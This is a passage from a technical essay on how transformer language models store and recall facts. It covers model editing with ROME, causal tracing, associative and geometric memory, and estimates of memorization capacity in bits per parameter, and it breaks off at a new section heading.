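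Meng and colleagues tried this in GPT-2 XL on 7,500 false statements from CounterFact, a collection they built. They checked whether the edited model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one, whether this held when they reworded the prompt, and whether the true answer remained more probable for similar subjects that the edit should not affect.

| | Prefers the new answer | Also when reworded | Similar subjects still right |
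|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22% | 25% | 78% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer | 100% | 88% | 40% |
| ROME | 100% | 96% | 75% |

ROME changed the chosen fact with little damage to neighbouring facts, and it worked best at the subject's last token in the middle layers, the location identified by tracing. This is impressive evidence that a change to one matrix can act as an entry for one subject. But the model also generated claims that the edit didn't contain. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine, a detail that must have come from what it had already learned about people in medicine.

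### Editing a layer where the fact was not

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) questioned whether causal tracing shows where a fact is stored. If it does, editing the layer it identifies should work better than editing another layer. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J gets right and edited each one at nine different layers. Many facts had their strongest traces outside layers 4 to 9, which ROME and its successor MEMIT normally edit, but edits within those layers usually succeeded anyway. At layer 6, ROME's default, edits worked slightly less well for facts with a stronger trace there (a correlation of −0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

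These figures partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average success was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But they also tried three other editing methods, and tasks such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation, so I don't think the objection is only a ceiling effect.

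Their explanation is that tracing shows where the network carries information about a fact while it processes a prompt, whereas editing shows where a change can alter the answer. Every layer adds its output to the same residual stream, so a large enough change in one layer can override what the others contribute. In the same way, someone could make a database return the wrong club by changing either the row for Oasis or the program that prints the result. A successful edit therefore does not prove that the fact was in the edited layer. Meng and colleagues had themselves conjectured that any of the middle layers could hold any fact, which fits the success of edits in many places but not the idea that each fact is stored in a single place.

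Later results depend on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares causal tracing with two other ways of locating recall in models that generate text by filling in masked words. All three methods identified much the same layers. In LLaDA, these were also the best layers to edit, with a correlation of 0.98. In Dream, editing worked across a much wider range of layers, and the correlation was only 0.33.

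The layer where causal tracing locates a fact can also change with the prompt's wording. In a few examples from *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), differently worded prompts placed the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20. Researchers still use tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Moir* (2026) does so for six models. It reports that recall in Llama-3.1-8B is concentrated in layers 2 to 8, but adds that the weights there do not store facts in isolation.

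### What an edit leaves unchanged

If an edit moves Oasis's first gig to a club in Liverpool, the model should also answer "Liverpool" when asked which city the band first played in. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which edited models often fail on questions that combine facts like this. Edits also work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that changing what the model says about the Space Needle does not change its answer when the prompt asks for Seattle's iconic landmark, which needs a second edit.

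These failures suggest that what a model learns about a fact in training is spread over more associations than an edit changes. By themselves, they are not evidence against retrieval, because changing one row of a database does not update other tables that depend on it either. Liu and colleagues also cite work in which carefully designed prompts made edited models give their original answers again. In those cases, the edit must have masked the old information without removing it from the weights.

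Their own experiments raise a more basic doubt about what an edit stores in the model. In one example, an edit changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. The edited model then completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English". It also tends to answer "English" when the prompt ends in "is not", and even when the statement used for the edit was that her mother tongue is *not* English. All nine editing methods they tested failed on negated prompts in all four datasets. The methods also did much worse when the model had to judge whether the new statement was true or false.

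The true-or-false test is probably more informative, since a model may repeat an associated word after "not" even without an edit. Liu and colleagues suspect that edits exploit shortcuts, as adversarial attacks do when they make tiny changes to an input to force a wrong output. The suspicion is plausible for ROME because its optimiser searches for any vector $v_*$ that produces the new answer, with a penalty for changing how the model describes the subject in general, and doesn't copy the way the network represents such a fact. The edit may therefore link "Darrieux" to "English" but encode little of the relation between them.

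### Storing more facts than there are dimensions

Edits show that a matrix can hold an added association. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, worked out how many it can hold at once. They gave each input $x$ a random embedding $e_x$ and each answer $y$ a random vector $u_y$, all of length 1 with $d$ components, and kept these fixed. To store $N$ facts, where $f(x)$ is the answer for $x$, they used Hebb's rule:

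$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\, e_x^\top .$$

For recall, the system gives every possible answer the score $u_y \cdot W e_x$ and picks the highest.

The right answer gets a score of 1 from its own pair, plus noise from the others. Two random vectors with $d$ components typically have an overlap of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so each of the other pairs adds or subtracts about $1/d$. Over $N$ facts, the total noise is about $\sqrt{N}/d$. With 1,000 components and 10,000 facts, the noise is about 0.1, so a wrong answer is very unlikely to score highest. If the embeddings had to have no overlap, the same matrix could hold only 1,000 facts, because at most 1,000 such vectors can be at right angles to each other.

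The number of stored facts can grow almost in proportion to $d^2$, the number of weights in the matrix. The vector the matrix returns blends many answers, but choosing the answer with the highest score removes the noise. As in Hopfield's network, recall can be exact even though every weight helps store thousands of items.

Nichani and colleagues extended the result to a one-layer transformer that has to find a subject and a relation among irrelevant tokens and give the right answer. It can recall every fact if the number of either MLP weights or attention weights grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts. When they trained such models on random facts, the number stored grew linearly with model size, and the models could make up for a smaller MLP with more attention weights. The theory therefore allows attention layers to store facts as well as MLP layers. They also proved that no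 method could do much better for arbitrary facts with fixed embeddings, since each answer takes a certain number of bits to specify.

In a simplified version of the model, training passed through a stage in which the output depended only on the relation, before the model had learned anything specific to the subject. Asked for the capital of France, a model at this stage would name a random country's capital.

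These results show what weights can do, but training does not always find the best solution. Vural and colleagues studied a similar model trained on a limited number of examples with a few steps of gradient descent. It can reach the best possible capacity when input sequences are short, but longer sequences require more examples or larger embeddings.

Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, designed an MLP memory by hand that completes a triple from any two of its parts. The memory has three units for each pair of subject and answer, one for each part that might be missing. It therefore uses different units to find the club from the band than to find the band from the club, which is consistent with the one-way effect of ROME's edits.

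They also mention a 2026 construction by Ravfogel and colleagues whose size grows only with the logarithm of the number of subjects. Arbitrary facts must still take up significant space. The limit Nichani and colleagues proved does not count the embeddings, so presumably the embeddings can hold much of the information if a model is free to choose them.

### Putting the old weights back

The component swap by Nguyen and colleagues is a more direct test of where a trained network stores what it has memorised. Restoring the old MLP weights brought back some recall of forgotten sequences. Since the sequences were random and the hybrid models had no further training, the old weights must have held information specific to those sequences. This result is also harder to explain away than a successful edit, because the restored weights came from ordinary training rather than from optimisation to force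 one answer.

Recall was above chance but incomplete. The attention weights had changed while the models learned the new sequences, so they probably no longer produced quite the cues that the old MLP had learned to respond to. Because they were trained from the earlier attention weights, they may also have kept traces of the old sequences, though not enough for recall with the new MLP. Testing the opposite hybrid, with old attention and new MLP weights, would help to show how much information about the sequences the attention weights stored.

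Another experiment by Nguyen and colleagues suggests that attention mostly learns something reusable. At intervals during training, they copied a model, froze the copy's attention weights, and trained only its MLP on sequences it had never seen. Copies made later in training learned the new sequences better, especially in larger models. When they set the attention weights to zero throughout, the models failed to learn the sequences at all.

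The models in the swap had only two tokens, whose embeddings could hold almost nothing about any one of 100,000 sequences. A language model recalling a fact about a band has embeddings for the pieces of every name. Geva and colleagues looked at the embeddings of a subject's tokens before any layer had processed them. For the most informative token, an average of 19% of the top words in GPT-2 XL and 29% in GPT-J were already related to the subject. Natural facts also have regularities that random digits lack, so a model can get part of the way to "the Boardwalk" from what it has learned about Manchester and its clubs. The swap shows that MLP weights can hold item-specific information when a model has nowhere else to store it and nothing to infer it from, but not how a large language model divides recall among MLP weights, embeddings and inference.

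## Answers summed from several sources and read from geometry

If a language model recalled a fact by a single look-up, one part of it would take in "Oasis" and "first gig" and output "the Boardwalk". Researchers can check this because every layer adds its output to the residual stream, and a nearly linear last step turns the final vector into a score for each word. The score for "Boardwalk" is therefore roughly the sum of the contributions from each attention head and MLP layer.

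Bilal Chughtai, Alan Cooney and Neel Nanda worked out these contributions in *Summing Up the Facts*, using 106 prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". They mainly studied Pythia-2.8b, a model with 2.8 billion weights. They also separated what each attention head drew from the subject's tokens ("The Colosseum") from what it drew from the relation's tokens ("is in the country of").

### Adding up partial answers

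They found four kinds of contribution. Some heads attend to the subject and raise the scores of things associated with it, such as Italy and Rome. They do this almost regardless of the question. For example, one head raised the score of "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the question was about his country. Other heads attend to the relation and raise the scores of many countries, whatever the subject. Mixed heads do both. The MLP layers at the last token raise the scores of many words that fit the relation.

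Invented scores for the Oasis question show how such contributions can single out an answer:

| Candidate | Added by "Oasis" | Added by "first gig" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| The Boardwalk | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| The Cavern Club | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The subject's scores alone would lead the model to answer "Manchester", and the relation's scores alone would lead it to name the Cavern Club, which is in Liverpool. Only the total favours the Boardwalk. Softmax turns the totals into probabilities of 58% for the Boardwalk and 21% for each of the others. Doubling all the scores raises the Boardwalk's probability to 79%. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that this is why slightly raising the scores of wrong answers does little harm, as long as the right one ends up well ahead.

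They call recall additive if several components each directly raise the score of the right answer, the components differ in which other words' scores they raise, and their sum favours the right answer even if some of them would not do so alone.

One mixed head in Pythia behaves much like the example. In its output for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the relation contributed 1.08 to "games" and 1.03 to "basketball". The name contributed another 0.40 to "basketball", which put it ahead by 1.43 to 1.35. The partial answers also show up in the model's final ranking. After "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", its top three words were France, Belgium (which fits only the relation) and Paris (which fits only the subject).

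Across all prompts, subject heads supplied 18% of the right answer's score, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%. These figures leave out several components that lower the score. Removing the direct contribution of any one of these four groups made predictions worse for all eight relations tested, though by very different amounts. For sports, the model's loss rose by 17% without the subject heads and by 483% without the MLP layers.

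More than half of the score therefore came from relation heads and MLP layers, whose contributions hardly depend on the subject. These components raise the scores of other countries about as much as Italy's, so the choice between Italy and Spain depends on what the model has learned about the Colosseum. Their large share of the score thus doesn't count against determination, the requirement that item-specific information alone fixes the answer.

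The same kind of sum could also produce a guess. Suppose a model has learned that Oasis came from Manchester, but nothing about their first gig. "Oasis" then raises the scores of everything in Manchester, "first gig" raises the scores of clubs, and some Manchester club gets the highest total. Additive recall could therefore be retrieval or reconstruction, depending on whether "Oasis" raises that club's score more than those of other Manchester clubs.

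Subject and relation were also less separate in a larger model. In Pythia-6.9b, heads that attended only to the relation often favoured the right sport for each athlete. Chughtai and colleagues traced this to information that had already moved from the athlete's name to the relation's tokens. When they blocked that movement, one such head instead raised the scores of much the same sports for every athlete.

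### Moving the question from one prompt to another

Other experiments change the contributions instead of measuring them. *Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) gave models a prompt about the capital of France and replaced the activation at its last token with one from a prompt about the language of Japan. When the replacement was in the middle layers, the models usually answered "French", applying the second prompt's question about language to France.

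At the layer where these swaps worked best, they succeeded 79 to 86% of the time across four models with roughly 3 to 8 billion weights. The models copied the other prompt's answer, "Japanese" in this case, at most 11% of the time. Copying became common only in later layers. Agarwal used short fill-in-the-blank prompts, including grammatical ones such as forming a past tense, so the result may not hold for longer questions.

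The activation from the middle layers encoded the request for a language but not the answer. A database query can likewise be changed to request a different column of the same row, so the separation of subject and relation is not evidence against retrieval.

Some facts depend on time as well as on the subject and relation. For example, "Cristiano Ronaldo played for" has no single answer without a year. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, studied prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" in four models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They found that the year affects the answer in two ways. In the early and middle layers, it changes the vector at the end of the player's name to favour the club he played for at the time. From the middle layers onwards, the last token also draws on the year directly. The two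 effects add together, and most prompts relied on both.

Most of the change the year produced was specific to the person or thing in the question. Niwa and colleagues used other subjects to estimate the signal that "2010" might add to every name, and it reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect. They also kept only subjects for which a model gave different, correct answers for at least two years. A model that had merely linked Ronaldo to Real Madrid would fail that test, so these cases are better evidence of item-specific information than a single right answer is.

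### Several layers, and more than one route

Geva and colleagues found that early MLP layers add information about a subject at the last token of its name. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, asked which layers are necessary for this step. One of their prompts is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model should complete with "German".

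They first looked for the layer after which the name needs no further processing. They copied the name's vectors from one layer into all the layers above and checked whether the model still answered "German". They used the earliest layer for which it did.

Next, they looked for layers that the model could skip. They ran the same prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English, and replaced the activations for Merkel's name with those for his in the layers they wanted to test. If the model still answered "German", it did not need to process Merkel's name in those layers. They made the longest skip that kept the right answer, then the next longest, until they had a short path of layers that was enough to produce it. To find a second path, they repeated the search without requiring it to end as early.

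They did this for 2,000 facts in each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B with 32 layers and Qwen3 8B with 36.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length, counting the embedding as a layer | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33% | 79% |
| Facts with a different second path | 80% | 83% |
| Average layer where the first path ends | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Average layer where the second path ends | 13.9 | 18.1 |

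For about a third of the facts, joining the early part of one path to the late part of the other also produced a third path that worked. The final vectors on a path were often not enough without the earlier ones. When Hochman and colleagues kept only the final vectors and used Gates's activations in all the earlier layers, Llama failed on 44.5% of the facts and Qwen on 56%. In those cases, later tokens must have drawn on the name before the model had finished processing it.

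Hochman and colleagues conclude that the common picture of facts stored in specific MLP layers is simplistic and misleading. Their results do rule out a look-up confined to one layer for most of these facts. They may also explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where tracing had not located them, since an edit can work by changing any step the answer depends on.

The evidence about storage is less direct, because the method does not distinguish between the reasons a layer might be necessary. The layer may supply "German", combine "Angela" with "Merkel", or put information into a form that later layers can use. It is also unclear whether the models use the second path normally or only when an experimenter disrupts the first. Redundancy is also compatible with retrieval, since a database can keep several copies of a row.

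### Positions that encode links

Another challenge to the look-up account concerns the embeddings. In the associative memories described earlier, an embedding works like an arbitrary label, and a separate matrix holds the links between labels. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with geometric memory, in which the positions of the embeddings encode the links.

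Let $\Phi(u)$ be the embedding of an entity $u$, and let $s(u,v)$ be the score for naming $v$ after $u$. In the simplest associative memory,

$$s(u,v) = \Phi(u)^\top W\,\Phi(v), \qquad W = \sum_{(a,b)} \Phi(a)\,\Phi(b)^\top ,$$

where the sum runs over all the linked pairs in the training data. In the simplest geometric memory, there is no matrix between the embeddings:

$$s(u,v) = \Phi(u) \cdot \Phi(v) .$$

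Suppose a network learns two links, one between Oasis and the Boardwalk and one between the Boardwalk and Manchester. If the three embeddings have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the associative memory scores each linked pair 1. It scores Oasis and Manchester 0, the same as any two unrelated things.

A geometric memory could place the three on a circle instead, with Oasis at 0°, the Boardwalk at 30° and Manchester at 60°. Each learned pair then has a score of 0.87, the cosine of 30°. Oasis and Manchester have a score of 0.5, although no training example linked them. A city on the opposite side of the circle from Oasis would have a score of −1. (In this simple version, every entity scores highest with itself. Real networks usually learn to suppress that answer.)

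The geometric memory contains information that was not explicit in the data, but it is less precise. Learned links are harder to distinguish from other possible links, and items can be close together even when no link exists between them.

### The path-star task

Noroozizadeh and colleagues used an artificial task to find out which kind of memory a neural network forms. The data describe a graph shaped like a railway map, with thousands of separate lines running out from one central station. All the lines have the same number of stations, and the station names are arbitrary. Given the last station on a line, the network has to name the first station out from the centre.

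The network learned every link between neighbouring stations, in both directions, and the answers for 75% of the lines. The researchers then tested it on the other lines, for which it had seen only the separate links.

With an associative memory, the network would have to look up the station before the last one, then the one before that, and so on back to the first, all internally before giving its answer. Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that training should hardly ever discover such a chain, because a partly correct chain gives no better answers than a wrong one. They argue that the difficulty grows exponentially with the length of the line, but describe the argument as an intuition and not a proof. To check it, they froze the embeddings so that only an associative memory was possible, and the networks failed to learn the task.

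Transformers with trainable embeddings named the right first station for up to 100% of the lines held back for testing, on maps with as many as 50,000 stations. With 10,000 lines to choose from, a random guess would be right one time in 10,000. Mamba networks, which have a different design, also succeeded. Yet transformers fail at a version of the task that puts the whole map in the prompt, even when the map is small.

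In the embeddings, the first and last stations on a line had moved closer to each other than to the stations on other lines, so the network could find the answer in one step by picking the neighbour of the central station that was closest to the last station. No training example had linked the two ends of a test line, so the network had no stored pair to retrieve and reconstructed the pair from the traces of the links between them.

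### Why the preference for geometry is a puzzle

Noroozizadeh and colleagues found the same pattern in networks trained only on links between neighbours, with no questions about whole lines, so the networks did not form a geometry just because the task rewarded it. They tested three other explanations, and their results did not support any of them.

A lack of room for a look-up matrix does not explain why the networks learned a geometry. On small graphs, the same networks could memorise every link with frozen embeddings, which forces them to use an associative memory. Training did not find a geometry more easily either. On a small path-star graph, an associative memory formed in two training steps, while a geometry took about 100. Compactness may not explain much, since an associative memory for sparse graphs like these needs at most about twice as much space as a geometry, and sometimes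 no more.

A simpler network provides part of an answer. It has only embeddings, with no layer in between that could hold a matrix of associations. To see what it learns, write the graph as a matrix $A$ with a 1 for every linked pair and a 0 for every other pair. One can split this matrix into patterns $e_i$, called eigenvectors, each with a strength $\lambda_i$:

$$A = \sum_i \lambda_i\, e_i e_i^\top, \qquad A^\ell = \sum_i \lambda_i^\ell\, e_i e_i^\top .$$

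The matrix $A^\ell$ counts the $\ell$-step routes between each pair of nodes. A pattern with a strength of 2 is twice as strong as a pattern with a strength of 1 for single links, but 32 times as strong for five-step routes. The strongest patterns therefore describe the large-scale structure of the graph. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained the simple network on single links, its embeddings kept mainly these patterns, even though they had room for the others.

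This explains where the information about distant stations comes from, but not why a deeper network forms a geometry when it could use a look-up matrix. Noroozizadeh and colleagues leave that question open. They also caution that their networks were fairly small and their graphs much tidier than natural language. They consider the associative account sufficient for facts with no connection to one another.

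### An MLP that selects an answer

If Oasis is close to both Manchester and the Boardwalk, closeness alone doesn't determine which one answers a given question about the band. The network also has to use the relation to choose between them. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this in which a subject's embedding holds all its answers and a small MLP selects one.

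In their construction, each answer has a code made of the numbers 1 and −1. Let Manchester be $(1,\ 1)$ and the Boardwalk $(1,\ -1)$. The embedding for Oasis stacks the two codes, with the home city first and the venue second:

$$(1,\ 1 \mid 1,\ -1) .$$

Attention adds the relation to this vector. The MLP then applies a penalty $c$ to every number in the stack, which is 0 for the part that the relation asks for and at least 2 for every other part. For each number $v$, it computes

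$$\max(v - c,\ 0) - \max(-v - c,\ 0) .$$

If $c = 0$, the result is $v$. If $c$ is 2 or more, the result is 0, because $v$ is always 1 or −1. The question about the first gig therefore gives $(0,\ 0 \mid 1,\ -1)$, and adding the two parts gives the code for the Boardwalk. The same MLP works for every band, and none of its weights store anything about Oasis.

To see whether training finds a similar solution, Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 subjects with up to 16 relations. They assigned the answers at random, so a network could only memorise them. In networks with large enough embeddings, a linear map for each relation could recover the answer from a subject's embedding almost perfectly. The answers could overlap within the vector, as in other superposed storage, whereas the construction keeps them in separate parts.

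This shows that the answers were in the embeddings, but the MLP might have stored them too. Ravfogel and colleagues checked this with the freeze-and-swap test. They froze the trained network and drew a new set of random facts. Using the linear maps they had already fitted, they calculated the embedding each subject would need to hold its new answers. They then swapped in these embeddings and queried the network without further training.

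The networks answered a substantial share of the new questions correctly, even though only the subjects' embeddings had changed. The new facts must therefore have been stored in those embeddings, and the MLP must have learned a general method for selecting an answer. If it had stored the old facts as look-up entries, it should have done no better than chance on the new ones.

As a control, Ravfogel and colleagues trained networks whose input embeddings stayed at their random starting values. These networks could also memorise the facts, but they needed larger embeddings and had to store the facts in their other weights. Their results on the freeze-and-swap test were near chance.

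Nguyen and colleagues found memorised sequences in the MLP weights instead, but the embeddings in their transformers had no room for the sequences. Here, every subject had its own embedding. In small models at least, where memorised facts are stored depends on which weights have room for them and are free to change.

Networks with embeddings that were too small also made errors that fit the selector account. With 16 relations and embeddings of 48 numbers, a network answered 59% of questions correctly. When it was wrong, it gave another answer belonging to the same subject 84% of the time, compared with 0.4% for random errors. It had found the right subject's information but selected the wrong part, like a database returning Oasis's home city when asked for the venue. A network with frozen embeddings and similar accuracy made this kind of error 39% of the time.

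These networks store facts in a different place and read them out in a different way than the look-up account describes, but they still show the features of retrieval. The answers were random, so each embedding must have held information specific to its subject, and that information stayed there between questions. When there was enough room, the relation selected one of the stored answers and the network returned it correctly. Superposition is a problem for determination only when the answers are so crowded that they interfere with one another.

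### The same structure in pretrained models

Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for linearly readable answers in five pretrained language models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights. For each relation, they fitted a linear map from the vector at the end of a subject's name to the first token of the answer, then tested it on subjects not used for fitting. At each model's best layer, the map ranked the right token first out of the whole vocabulary for 58 to 66% of facts about people and 33 to 46% of facts about films.

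A second test used facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata that the models could already recall. The maps produced the correct answer for 53 to 55% of these facts in three models, while always giving the most common answer was correct for 14 to 18%.

This evidence is weaker than the freeze-and-swap test because it shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it. Some of the information may also be general rather than specific to the person. In the two Llama models, the maps were right for about 85% of the languages people speak but only 30 to 35% of their birthplaces. A name often indicates a person's language, as "Astrid Lindgren" does, but much less often their birthplace.

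The answers were also harder to read from the input embeddings than from later layers, and the layers where they were easiest to read were mostly in the second half of the network. In large models, the stack of answers therefore seems to build up as the network processes a name. The early MLP layers that Geva and colleagues studied may still work as look-up tables that fill the stack, and later parts of the network may select from it. Ravfogel and colleagues ran the freeze-and-swap test only on their one-layer networks, so this combination is still a hypothesis for pretrained models.

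## How many bits a network can store

Storing an arbitrary fact uses some of a network's capacity, whether the fact is in MLP weights or in embeddings. Several teams have measured that capacity, usually in bits per parameter, where a parameter is a single weight.

### The information in a fact

The information in a fact depends on what else could have been true. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely answers, and two bits settle a choice between four. In general, an answer with probability $p$ carries

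$$-\log_2 p$$

bits. If someone was born in one of 1,000 equally likely cities, the name of the city carries $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits.

Other knowledge can reduce this number. Someone who knows nothing about Oasis might have to choose among 1,000 clubs for the band's first gig. Someone who knows the band started out in Manchester might have only eight to choose from, and would need 3 more bits.

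In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) wrote short biographies of invented people, drawing each person's details at random from fixed lists so that they could count the bits exactly.

| Detail | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | 67,200 | 16.0 |
| City of birth | 200 | 7.6 |
| University | 300 | 8.2 |
| Subject studied | 100 | 6.6 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.0 |
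| Pronoun | 2 | 1.0 |
| City of work | Set by the employer | 0 |

This comes to about 47.6 bits per person before rounding. The city of work adds no bits, because everyone works where their employer has its headquarters. A model that has learned each person's employer and each employer's location can derive the city without storing it separately for each person.

### Memorization beyond the general pattern

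Real text has no list of possible answers, and a model can predict much of it from general patterns. *How much can language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes generalization, which is information a model has about the process that produced its training data, from unintended memorization, which is information about the particular dataset. In one of the paper's examples, a good model can correctly answer a sum even if it never saw that sum in training.

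To separate the two, they compare the trained model with a reference model of the general pattern. The comparison uses the fact that a model that assigns probabilities can also compress data, since an item with probability $p$ can be written in $-\log_2 p$ bits. Unintended memorization is the number of bits that the trained model saves beyond the reference model. In simplified form, for an item $x$, it is

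$$\log_2 p_{\text{trained}}(x) - \log_2 p_{\text{reference}}(x),$$

or zero if the trained model saves nothing.

Suppose the reference model has general information about bands and clubs and gives the Boardwalk a probability of 1 in 1,000, while the trained model gives it 1 in 2. Specifying the club takes about 10 bits with the reference model and 1 bit with the trained model, so the trained model has memorised about 9 bits. For the sum 17 + 25, both models give 42 a probability close to 1, so the difference in bits is close to zero.

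The result depends on the reference model. If the reference model had also been trained on text about the band's early gigs, it would give the Boardwalk a higher probability, and the measured memorization would be lower even though the model being measured was the same.

Random data avoids this problem because it has no general pattern. The best possible reference model can only guess, so every bit saved is memorization. As the dataset grows, the number of memorized bits rises until the model is full, then levels off. That level is the model's capacity, which Morris and colleagues estimate at about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models.

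### Why the estimates differ

Other teams have found lower figures. Song and Ye (2026) measured capacity in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, a study of grokking, in which a model memorises its training examples first and learns the general rule only much later. They used much the same method as Morris and colleagues, but on tiny transformers with about 5,500 to 21,000 weights.

| | Training data | What counts as stored | Bits per parameter |
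|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random sequences | Every bit saved compared with guessing | 3.6 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures | Invented biographies | Bits saved on names and personal details | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures | Invented biographies | Bits saved on names and personal details | 1 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random sequences of 100 zeros and ones | Whole sequences, if the model predicts 90% of the digits | 0.5 to 1 |
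| Song and Ye | Random labels | Every bit saved compared with guessing | 0.8 |

Repetition explains part of the difference. An exposure is one occurrence of a fact during training, whatever the wording. Allen-Zhu and Li used 50 sentence templates for each detail, so a person's birthday could appear 1,000 times without the same biography being repeated. With 1,000 exposures, their best models stored between 2 and 2.3 bits per parameter, and cutting the exposures to 100 roughly halved this.

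Nguyen and colleagues showed their models some sequences far more often than others, to imitate natural text. In the training runs of their 12-layer models, the most common sequence appeared about 4.2 million times and the rarest about 42 times, so rare sequences were much less likely to be learned. But the number of exposures a network needs is not fixed. After a switch to new sequences, their largest one-layer model learned some of them from a single presentation.

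Their counting rule was also strict, since a half-learned sequence counted for nothing. Even a perfect memory would only just pass the threshold on a rare sequence. It takes about 17 digits to tell 100,000 random sequences apart, and until then the memory has to guess which one it is reading. It would get roughly nine digits wrong, for an accuracy of about 91%. Nguyen and colleagues warn that their estimate may depend on the threshold, the length of the sequences and the training settings.

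Song and Ye used strong dropout, which randomly switches off some activations during training, and strong weight decay, which keeps pulling the weights towards zero. Both discourage memorization. Song and Ye chose these settings because they were studying how models learn a rule. They describe their figure as the storage the models achieved under these conditions, not as an upper limit.

The gap between 2 and 3.6 is harder to explain. A model trained on biographies also has to learn English sentences, and the count for biographies leaves out what the model stores about them. That may account for some of the gap, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

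Even the highest figure is well below the 16 bits that computers commonly use to store a weight. When Allen-Zhu and Li rounded their trained models' weights to 8 bits, the models lost almost no knowledge, but rounding to 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. By comparison, a classical Hopfield network can store at most 0.138 random patterns per unit, or about 0.28 bits per distinct weight.

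The network's design mattered less than one might expect from the look-up account. When Allen-Zhu and Li removed every MLP layer, models with 1,000 exposures still stored about 2 bits per parameter. With 100 exposures, removing the MLP layers reduced capacity by more than a third. MLP layers may therefore help a model learn facts quickly, but a transformer can store just as much per parameter without them given enough exposures.

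Reusing the same weights does not add storage either. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built models that run their input through the same layers several times before answering. The extra passes made the models much better at combining facts, but capacity stayed at about 2 bits per parameter. More computation can help a model use the facts it has stored, but it can't supply an arbitrary fact missing from its weights.

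### Fifty thousand facts in a very narrow network

In October 2026, Basareh and colleagues reported a result that seems to conflict with a fixed number of bits per parameter. They trained one-layer transformers on random triples and looked for the narrowest network that could learn them all without a mistake. A network's width is the number of components in the vector for each token. As the number of facts rose from 45 to 49,920, the width required rose only from about 3 to 19. It grew with the logarithm of the number of facts:

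$$d \approx 2.76 \ln(N + 80.6) - 10.1,$$

where $d$ is the width and $N$ the number of facts.

A layer of width 19 has 4,617 weights. The objects in the largest dataset came from a list of 16,640 entities, so each fact carries about 14 bits, and all the facts together carry about 700,000 bits. To hold all this information, the layer would have to store about 152 bits in each weight, several times more than the computer uses to represent a weight.

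The layer doesn't have to store it, because the network also has an embedding for every entity. The number of embeddings grows in proportion to the number of facts.

| Facts | Width | Weights in the layer | Weights in the embeddings | Bits per parameter overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 780 | 9 | 1,107 | 2,367 | 1.80 |
| 6,240 | 14.3 | about 2,700 | about 30,000 | 2.11 |
| 49,920 | 19 | 4,617 | 316,217 | 2.18 |

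In the largest network, the embeddings make up 99% of the weights. Each entity is the subject of three facts, worth about 42 bits in total, and has an embedding of 19 numbers. That is 2.2 bits per number, close to the figure Allen-Zhu and Li found for biographies. As the dataset grows, each fact carries more bits because there are more entities to choose from, and each embedding gets longer. Both grow with the logarithm of the number of facts, so bits per parameter can level off while the width keeps increasing.

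Basareh and colleagues also kept the number of facts at 9,216 and varied the number of entities. With 9,216 entities and one relation, a width of 6 was enough. With 96 entities and 96 relations, there was less room in the embeddings because there were far fewer of them, so the layer had to be larger and the width had to be 45. Counting bits in the same way gives about 2.2 per parameter in the first network and 1.8 in the second, even though about three quarters of the second network's weights are in the layer.

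The logarithmic growth in width is therefore compatible with linear capacity. Basareh and colleagues report the overall count. They also suggest that language models may hold substantially more than earlier estimates imply, but the count gives little support for that. A language model builds names out of a fixed set of tokens, so it does not gain an embedding for each new band it reads about. The experiments did not test whether width still grows logarithmically when the embedding table stays the same size.

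Measured capacity depends heavily on training. Basareh and colleagues trained their networks on each fact up to 40,000 times and searched many combinations of training settings. When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the networks had to be much wider to store the same facts.

Thorough tuning also let the networks use regularities in the data. In one dataset, every relation worked in both directions, as "sibling of" does, so half of the facts followed from the other half. Well-tuned networks could learn a dataset like this with a smaller width than they needed for the same number of random facts, but networks with limited tuning needed the same width for both.

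### Seven terabytes of text in 3.6 gigabytes

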